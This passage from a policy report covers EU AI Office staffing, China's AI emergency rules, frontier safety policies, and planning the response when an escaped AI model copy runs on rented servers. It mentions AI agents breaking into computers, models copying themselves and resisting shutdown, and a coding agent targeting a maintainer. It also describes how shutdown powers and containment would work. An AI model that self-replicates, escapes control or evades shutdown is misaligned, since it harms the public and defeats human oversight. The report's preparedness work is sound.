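In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. At the end of July the Commission announced that 38 more people would monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff, still fewer than the 100 that the Code's drafters had recommended a year earlier. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160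 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports.

Britain's institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce. The drafters of the Code admired how it recruited them, using its own headhunters, making decisions quickly and paying unusually well for a government body. They warned that the EU would lose candidates to the institute unless the Commission changed its hiring rules.

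The comparison is slightly unfair, because the AI Office needs fewer testers than an institute that runs the tests itself. It can make companies test their own models and hand over the results. It can also draw on the scientific panel, the EU's cyber security agency and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification is probably the best use of additional staff, because a fine of 3% of turnover will not deter a company that expects nobody to notice errors in its report, and an official who cannot reproduce a test has little basis for ordering a recall.

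The drafters had also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines. The office has made some progress on this. In November it briefed its advisory forum on new AI capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research.

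## AI incidents in China's emergency management system

Since 2025, China's leaders have been extending the country's long-established system for managing floods, earthquakes and epidemics to AI, though China has not passed a general AI law like the European Union's. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a National Emergency Response Plan that included AI security risks among the dangers officials must monitor. In April, President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership, to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the speech but concludes that arrangements for preventing an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

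### One mention in the national plan

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*) in June 2024. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. It covers four kinds: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order, such as terrorism. The national emergency plan sets out who does what when one happens.

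That plan mentions AI only once. In the text published by Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, "AI security" comes at the end of a long list of things to monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. The separate list of emergencies includes network, data and information security incidents, which count as accidents, but not AI security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates the response to those incidents, but the plan gives no agency responsibility for AI.

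Zhang and colleagues take AI's listing alongside earthquakes and epidemics as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The wording supports the more modest conclusion that officials want early warning of problems. If an AI agent attacked a bank, the CAC would presumably lead the response, because the attack would be a network security incident. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the National Health Commission would deal with the outbreak. China, like Britain, would therefore organise its response mostly around the consequences of an AI incident. But China at least lists AI among the risks to monitor for sudden emergencies, whereas Britain classes it as a chronic risk.

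### The four phases of an AI emergency

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. An AI agent in a Chinese company's data centre could begin breaking into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Preventing an AI incident would mostly be the company's job. Since August 2023, the CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required some AI services offered to the public to register and pass a security assessment before launch. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for the assessment to cover and requires an emergency plan, although the standard is only "recommended". Zhang and colleagues propose that developers also decide in advance what they would do if a model became dangerous, warn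 one another about threats, and have a direct channel to the authorities.

For the monitoring phase, the national plan has four warning levels, which rise from blue through yellow and orange to red. Officials can base a flood warning on the height of a river, but for AI someone would first have to decide what to measure. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards, issued guidelines recommending that generative AI providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Such monitoring might catch a customer asking for malware, but it would do little about an agent in an unmonitored internal test. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest regular tests for dangerous abilities. They also want cloud companies to look for signs that a model is copying itself.

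Once the attack began, the company would have to contain it immediately and report it truthfully to the local authorities. The plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal such reports. In principle, provincial governments command the response to the two most serious grades of emergency, while cities and counties handle the rest. If an emergency is too big for one level of government, a higher level takes charge, and the central leadership can set up a national command.

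These rules assume that an emergency has a location. The agent's developer might be in one province, its data centre in another and its victims all over the country, so officials could lose hours working out who was in charge. Beijing could avoid this delay by taking over at the start, and the plan instructs officials to escalate unlikely but very dangerous cases quickly. Officials can also suspend business and production after issuing a warning, before any harm has occurred. They could probably use this power to close a data centre, but the plan does not discuss switching off a model. Under the scholars' proposals, developers would suspend public and internal access to a dangerous model, and cloud companies would cut off the computers it needed to spread.

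In the recovery phase, the central government investigates the most serious emergencies. Investigators establish the causes, the losses and who was responsible, and officials use the findings to hold people to account. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which software companies use to encourage engineers to describe their mistakes honestly. It would be hard to combine the two approaches in one inquiry, because an engineer who had given an AI agent too many permissions would have good reason to keep quiet if admitting it could lead to punishment.

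A ministry can add detail that the national plan lacks, as the industry ministry did for data security incidents in October 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *PRC Issues Emergency Response Plan for Data Security Incidents for Trial Implementation* (2024). The nearest equivalent for AI is TC260's guidelines, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* describes as support for service providers and others who handle incidents.

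China's emergency-response guidelines for AI services sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The level depends partly on the importance of the affected services and data and on the size of business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). A scale based partly on losses works well for a data leak, but it could rank an escaped AI agent too low in the first few hours, when the agent has done little damage and is easiest to stop.

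### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The fullest official description of severe AI risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, first published in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls that version a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, is also non-binding, but its measures for a system's whole life cycle replace what *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) calls a static list of risks.

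In the document, "loss of control" refers to two different dangers. "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons means that terrorists or extremists could obtain such knowledge from an AI system. Most other governments would call this misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with dangerous uses.

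The term also covers people losing control of the AI system itself. Version 2.0 makes preventing this a principle of governance and calls for more agreement on tackling it together. This meaning is closer to the one in the European Code of Practice, but a principle in a guidance document does not oblige any developer to test for the problem.

The framework's technical measures against the weapons risk include removing sensitive material from a model's training data. This should help, but the framework notes that terrorists might get the information through retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents while answering. A model could still find and explain a paper on a pathogen that was not in its training data.

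The framework also proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how widely, and how intelligent it is. A modest model that controlled part of a power grid could then rank as riskier than a stronger one that only wrote essays. A threshold based on training compute would not produce that ranking. But grading by use is difficult for open-weight models, since developers can't know where people will run them. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 pays much more attention to these models than its predecessor did, because Chinese developers have released so many of them. Open-weight models also weaken the response phase, because neither Chinese officials nor the European Commission could recall downloaded copies.

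### Why agents need different rules from content

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly regulate content. Under the Interim Measures, providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. Services must register if they could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so the duty depends on political influence rather than technical ability. Since September 2025, separate rules have also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, some visible to users and others hidden in the file's metadata, where platforms can detect them.

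Officials worry about the actions AI agents take. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions, faulty settings or a malicious takeover could lead to unauthorised operations. Central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that posed a risk. In May 2026 the authorities issued "opinions" on agents, which are policy documents that guide ministries and local governments and are often followed by detailed rules.

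Labels and content filters would do little to prevent the dangers described in these warnings. An agent that deletes a database may produce no public content, and the command it uses can look exactly like one its user wanted. To regulate such agents, officials need to know which systems they can access and whether a person can interrupt them.

| Text | Date | Legal status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
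| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | What public services generate |
| Basic Security Requirements | April 2025 | Recommended standard | Content, discrimination, rights and reliability |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Binding | Recognising AI-generated content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including weapons and loss of control |
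| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | Handling incidents at generative AI services |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | Cyber security, with new language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance | AI agents |

Apart from the new language in the Cybersecurity Law, the binding texts deal with content, and the most severe risks appear mainly in guidance. In a February 2024 draft of its security requirements, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the 31 risks in the 2025 standard are more ordinary. The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so a company doesn't have to register a model it uses only for its own research.

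### Developers' safety policies as an early warning

Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies to warn the government earlier of severe risks. Under such a policy, which works much like the capability tiers in the European Code of Practice, a developer chooses its safeguards before a model is dangerous enough to need them, then tests its models at set intervals. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards and, under some policies, informs the government.

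Zhang and colleagues compare this to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity. Both systems are meant to detect danger before it causes damage. But seismologists have nothing to gain from a low reading, whereas a developer whose tests find a danger in its own model may have to delay a profitable launch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies might underreport what they find.

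One proposal is to make safety policies part of registration. Providers already have to submit documents and pass an assessment, so regulators could require one more document and add tests for catastrophic risks. This is practical because it wouldn't need a new agency or, probably, a new law. Its main weakness is that registration just before a public launch would come too late for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during internal testing.

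Chinese developers already have a template in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The first version introduced "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should strengthen its protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or further development.

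One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The framework recommends using sets of biology questions to measure how close a model is to this line. These tests are cheap to run and easy to compare, but the laboratory trial of 153 novices showed that people with access to a knowledgeable model may still fail at the practical work. A yellow line based on written questions would therefore probably give some false alarms, which is tolerable in an early-warning system as long as developers don't learn to ignore the warnings.

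Companies can also change or withdraw voluntary policies whenever they want. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to put such commitments into binding rules.

### Who tests Chinese models, and what they publish

Several Chinese organisations test models for severe risks, but they publish few of the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and reported in November 2025 that two were high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own tests for frontier risks, and outside researchers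 have found them increasingly similar to British and American tests.

A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyber attacks, but it did not publish the results. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing models before release, and five more joined an updated version in 2025. However, a commitment to test models does not give the public or other governments access to the results.

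This reticence extends beyond China. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, all three Chinese signatories and five from other countries had not done so. British and American government testers have supplied some of the missing information, publishing their own assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026.

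There is even less evidence about emergency exercises. The national plan requires the bodies that write emergency plans to rehearse them regularly, and officials who fail to do so can face consequences. But China has not made any agency responsible for AI emergencies, so it isn't clear who would have to organise a rehearsal. Zhang and colleagues propose simulations but do not describe any that China has held for AI. Officials may have held some in private, but other countries would still not know whom to call or how quickly China could stop a model. Qiao and colleagues surveyed 24 countries and found that weak incident reporting and emergency response are common elsewhere too.

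CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on governing AI safety, says that AI is becoming harder to test, that defences are still at an exploratory stage, and that traditional management methods do not fit it well. An emergency system designed for floods and factory accidents is one such method, so adapting it to AI is harder than adding "AI security" to its watch list.

### Fast orders and slow information

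Central control should help China respond quickly. The government can order companies, cloud providers and local officials to act without negotiating a voluntary agreement, and the plan allows it to suspend business before an emergency fully develops. The restrictions on OpenClaw show that regulators can act soon after a new technology spreads, but they are limited evidence because telling state employees not to use a program is much easier than stopping an agent that is trying to keep running.

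Quick orders also depend on accurate information, and critics see getting that information as the system's greatest weakness. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. The 2025 plan forbids officials to suppress urgent reports and normally requires a first press conference within 24 hours of a major emergency. But it also tells officials to guide public opinion, and in a national emergency the party's propaganda department may help organise the release of information. An engineer at an AI company might not know which instruction would take priority if a report embarrassed a leading Chinese developer.

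The government's other interests add to the problem. A legal scholar cited by Zhang and colleagues points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them, buys from them and regulates them. A 2025 State Council policy also encourages the use of AI in virtually every industry between 2025 and 2035. Officials who are judged on how fast their province adopts AI have a reason to play down early signs of trouble.

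Other critics argue that the focus on political content draws attention away from severe risks. The Asia Society, an American organisation, concludes that controlling information comes first in the government's unstated ranking of AI risks. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful because the content rules have created a register, compulsory assessments and monitoring that regulators could extend to other dangers. They are probably right about these procedures, which many countries lack, but the expertise is harder to transfer. Someone who can tell whether a chatbot's answer is politically acceptable may not be able to tell whether its advice on growing a virus would work, and a company that has spent months preparing for a content assessment may have learned little about how its AI agents behave.

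### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an international body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* interpreted the plan as a challenge to American influence over AI rules. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair".

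The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil and Serbia. Fudan University (2026) reported that more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

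United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Many developing countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI, so the organisation could give them a say and help them train specialists. The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in the global South.

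That work could make countries better prepared, but helping them during an emergency would also require agreed contacts, common criteria for reporting incidents and a way to ask another country to stop a model. In November, China was still working to bring the organisation into operation. For now, a government that traced an attack by an AI agent to servers in China would have to contact Beijing directly.

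## Planning the response to an AI emergency

Governments test models and regulate their developers to try to prevent AI emergencies. If one happens anyway, officials will have to find the system responsible, stop it and repair the damage, possibly within hours and with help from companies and countries they cannot command.

Researchers began studying how to respond to an AI emergency before there were real incidents to learn from. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. Loss of control was one of their three scenarios. In October 2025 the American research organisation RAND published an outline of a response plan for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues consider the outline detailed on that danger but say it does not address others. Other proposals cover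 who should be in charge, when to involve foreign governments and which powers to prepare first.

A hypothetical emergency shows where the proposals fit. It adds invented details to a one-sentence scenario from Mengesha and colleagues. A company in California has developed a powerful model but not released it. A copy turns up in a commercial data centre in England, running on computers that someone has rented by the hour. The company did not put it there and cannot switch it off.

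### Who would notice

Three parties could notice the copy, and none of them is a government. The developer might find signs that its model's weights had left its systems. The cloud company renting out the computers can see that a customer is using a lot of them, but not necessarily why. A victim would notice a break-in without knowing its cause, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

Developers hold almost all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least incentive to report it, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) says that independent evaluators do little to check developers' own monitoring. It recommends that governments track computing resources, which would give officials a source of warning that does not depend on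 the developer.

Reporting laws might not ensure that the British government is told. California requires developers to report a loss of model weights only if harm has followed, as Gomez and colleagues note, and this copy has not harmed anyone yet. The EU's five-day deadline might not apply to a model that the company has never sold, and Britain has no general reporting duty. The British government might therefore first hear of the incident from the cloud company, or from an American official whom the developer told as a courtesy. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, recommended in September 2025 that Parliament require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.

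### Who would be in charge

The National Cyber Security Centre would probably respond first, because an unexplained program on rented servers looks like a cyber incident. But the AI Security Institute has the staff to judge what the model can do. The two bodies are still working out how to handle incidents involving agents, and it is not clear which minister would lead.

The choice of lead agency could also depend on whether a person stole the model or the model copied itself, which nobody would know on the first day. A theft would be a matter for the police, or for the intelligence services if another state was behind it. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it early. Similarly, international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. A government could choose the lead agency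 based on what is happening, without waiting to learn the cause, and change it if investigators later find that someone stole the model.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs very little. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, proposes giving AI security institutes formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. This would put technical experts close to the decisions. It could also make developers more guarded with the institutes, which currently depend on their goodwill.

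Officials also need to know when an event is serious enough to count as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control by severity and duration. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, introduces a warning framework with five severity levels.

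A scale based on harm works badly for the copy in England, which has done no harm so far. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the case anyway. Their framework requires immediate escalation for loss of developer control, removal of a model's weights, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compare this to the rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Early escalation will produce some false alarms, but it makes sense when there is little time to intervene and the harm could be irreversible.

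### What could stop the computers

The fastest way to stop an uncontrolled model running in the cloud is to telephone the cloud company and ask it to suspend the customer's account. Once the company knew what it was hosting, it would have good reason to agree, but it might still hesitate, perhaps because the same machines run a hospital's booking system or because the customer threatens to sue.

CLTR concluded that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies could adopt similar laws.

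An order to the developer would achieve little in this scenario, because the developer has already lost control. Officials would need power over the data centre. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones also proposed shutdown powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

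The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available or was developed abroad. This is a strong objection to banning a model that anyone can download, but a much weaker one when a single copy is running in one building in England. In October ministers said they would explore strengthening the Bill against loss of control, so the rejection may not be final.

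American officials would have similar trouble if the data centre were in Virginia. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped system by cutting off its electricity. They think officials would most want to cut the power in a case like this one, where the system is moderately dangerous and officials can identify the hardware it runs on. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a valid order might fail, because officials might not be able to locate the system, and on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

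Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government shut down rogue models in an emergency, according to *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026). An official with that power would still need the right address, an engineer who could isolate the right machines and a plan for their other users.

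### Which other countries would have to help

Britain would need American help first, because the people who know the model work in California. They could tell British officials what it can do, how to recognise a copy and whether other copies might exist. If a second copy were running in another country, that country's authorities would be best placed to stop it.

Gomez and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding when to involve other governments. Officials assess an incident against eight criteria, then escalate it for international coordination, send an alert or take no international action. They would first check whether AI contributed to the incident and whether any exclusion applied, such as one for military systems. The copy in England would then meet the third criterion, immediate escalation, so officials could skip the other five, which cover patterns among smaller incidents, the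 severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

A trial of the procedure on ten documented cases produced five escalations, two alerts and three decisions to take no action. One alert concerned a coding agent that had publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. This is a practical problem for the third criterion, since officials can hardly confirm that a developer has lost control without knowing who the developer is.

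Escalation also needs somebody at the other end. Wilkinson and colleagues propose several things that governments could prepare in advance:

- draft agreements that countries could adopt quickly, with the main obligations already worked out
- private channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow
- standing contacts between technical experts, who can often exchange information faster than diplomats

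Draft agreements have worked before. American officials had a full draft text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting cooperation when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, and institutions to coordinate the response already exist. The copy in England would meet few of these conditions. The model is American but its victims might not be, and governments might argue for weeks over whether a person had stolen it. In the first few days, a hotline would be more useful than a draft treaty.

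If the model had spread widely, acting alone at short notice would be risky and would probably not be enough. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread around the world.

### How officials would know it was over

Stopping the machines in England would end only the first stage of the emergency. Gomez and colleagues use four layers of recovery to judge whether damage is reversible, and officials could use the same layers as a checklist:

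1. **Containment:** the copy has stopped running and is not spreading.
2. **Control:** the developer or the authorities can control every known copy.
3. **Technical repair:** engineers have restored the systems that the model changed and replaced any login details it obtained.
4. **Social recovery:** services are working normally, and people who suffered harm have received help.

The second layer is the hardest to confirm, because no search can prove that another copy does not exist. Officials would have to settle for a standard of evidence, such as a fixed number of weeks in which the developer, the cloud companies and foreign partners had all searched and found nothing. They should set this standard before an emergency, because a minister under pressure to reopen a data centre will be tempted to lower it.

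Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for the worse case of losing control of an AI, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The framework combines response, which means containing and neutralising the threat, with resilience, which means having infrastructure and institutions that can limit a catastrophe. Resilience would matter more over time if officials could never be sure they had found every copy of the AI.

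### Exercises with American officials

RAND has rehearsed a much larger emergency in a two-hour exercise, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, including all 11 in the fourth.

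The scenario began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week into the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. An attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, it would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. Because the players could not prepare for war with China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and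 isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

The players also found they had few practical options. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but did not know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When deciding which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors. Most of the experts who could analyse the AI worked for private companies. The players said the United States had not worked out a plan for such a crisis or built the means to carry one out.

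Four short sessions with an extreme scenario cannot show what federal agencies can do, and most of the players were analysts. But several had held senior posts, so their view that no plan existed deserves some weight. Slow attribution was also realistic, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed. CLTR wants Britain to test its readiness regularly, with leading AI companies taking part.

### Planning by capability

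An exercise shows what a government lacks in one scenario. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, identifies abilities that would be useful across many scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI, partly because it does not require officials to estimate how likely each disaster is. Risk registers rely on such estimates, which is a known weakness.

They define a capability as an action paired with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". They list 65 capabilities and plan to rate them against 28 scenarios, which cover four threats: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

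Planners who choose scenarios freely tend to pick whatever worries them at the time. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the US government used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this bias by declaring three axes for each threat in advance, each with two possible values. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun recursive self-improvement. The team looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, preferring the more severe if several fit. The choice of axes can still be biased, but critics can see the axes and suggest others.

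A rater then puts each capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable (A):** the scenario creates a need for it.
- **Deployable (D):** a competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
- **Necessary (N):** nothing else could realistically replace it.

A power to order a data centre to stop a model would apply to the copy in England, but ministers would need a new law before they could use it. They would need the power if the cloud company refused to help.

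If the capability is applicable, the rater also scores its effectiveness (E) and side effects (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from negligible to major, where major means that the capability changes the course of the crisis. Side effects run from low, where the only losses are money and effort, to severe, where harm lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the AI.

A government can combine the ratings in several ways. The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious damage:

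no-regret score = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

The ratings in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Scenario | Convene a response team chosen in advance | Order a data centre to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy on rented computers in England | A yes, E 2, X 1: counts | A yes, E 3, X 2: counts |
| AI-run cyberattack from a data centre that hospitals also use | A yes, E 2, X 1: counts | A yes, E 2, X 3: does not count |
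| Outbreak of a pathogen designed with AI | A yes, E 2, X 1: counts | A no: does not count |
| Copies in dozens of countries | A yes, E 1, X 1: does not count | A yes, E 1, X 2: does not count |
| **No-regret score** | **3** | **1** |

The response team ranks first under the no-regret rule. But if the government counted only measures that could decide the outcome (E = 3 and X ≤ 2), the team would score 0 and the shutdown order would score 1. The rule also ignores whether a capability is deployable, so a high score means the capability is worth having, whether or not the government has it.

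### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They did the rating themselves, covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each capability at most twice. They treat the resulting ranking as tentative.

Coordination is useful in almost all scenarios but rarely stops a crisis by itself. Coordination measures, particularly mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked first under most rules for counting measures, but not when only decisive measures counted. In that case, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in the places where people were using it qualified in 32%, the highest share.

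Loss of control was the most demanding threat. Some of these scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If a government had a 90% chance of having each capability, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). In practice, a missing capability might only weaken a response, but yes-or-no gates cannot distinguish a weakened response from a failed one.

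The pilot also measured the gap between the capabilities each scenario requires and those a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentrations of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can provide more of what is needed. Ministries that already handle outbreaks and hacking would therefore gain less from new preparations than whichever body must handle an uncontrolled model.

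These numbers depend on guesses. No state has ever shut down an escaped frontier model, so nobody knows from experience how well a shutdown order would work or whom it would hurt. More raters would show how far experts disagree, but they could all share the same mistaken assumption. The choice of scenarios also affects the result, because Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight. Adding more scenarios of one type would raise the score of whatever helps with that type.

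The ratings probably overstate the value of coordination, because each capability is rated as if everything it hands over to were already in place. A response team, for example, is rated as if it could call on a legal power to stop the computers involved. British ministers do not have that power, and the team would be worth less until they do. Naming a team is still a sensible first step because it costs little, but a government that stopped there could have a well-organised team with no measures it could order.

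### The dispute over emergency powers

Critics of shutdown powers worry that using them could harm people unconnected to the emergency. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. A data centre may serve thousands of customers, and a widely used model may be built into software without its users knowing. RAND's players recognised that their emergency measures would have serious social and economic effects but could not say how large these would be.

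The other concern is abuse. A minister with the power to close a data centre could also use that power to silence a newspaper or a political opponent whose website runs there. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In two of the RAND runs, players discussed building shutdown switches into networked products and raised concerns about civil rights and security. An attacker who gained control of the switches could cause the disruption they were meant to prevent.

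Governments may intervene in an AI emergency even without a written power to do so. The US government had published no criteria when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues propose setting the conditions for emergency decisions in advance and making them subject to democratic accountability. A narrow law that did this could protect companies as well as the public.

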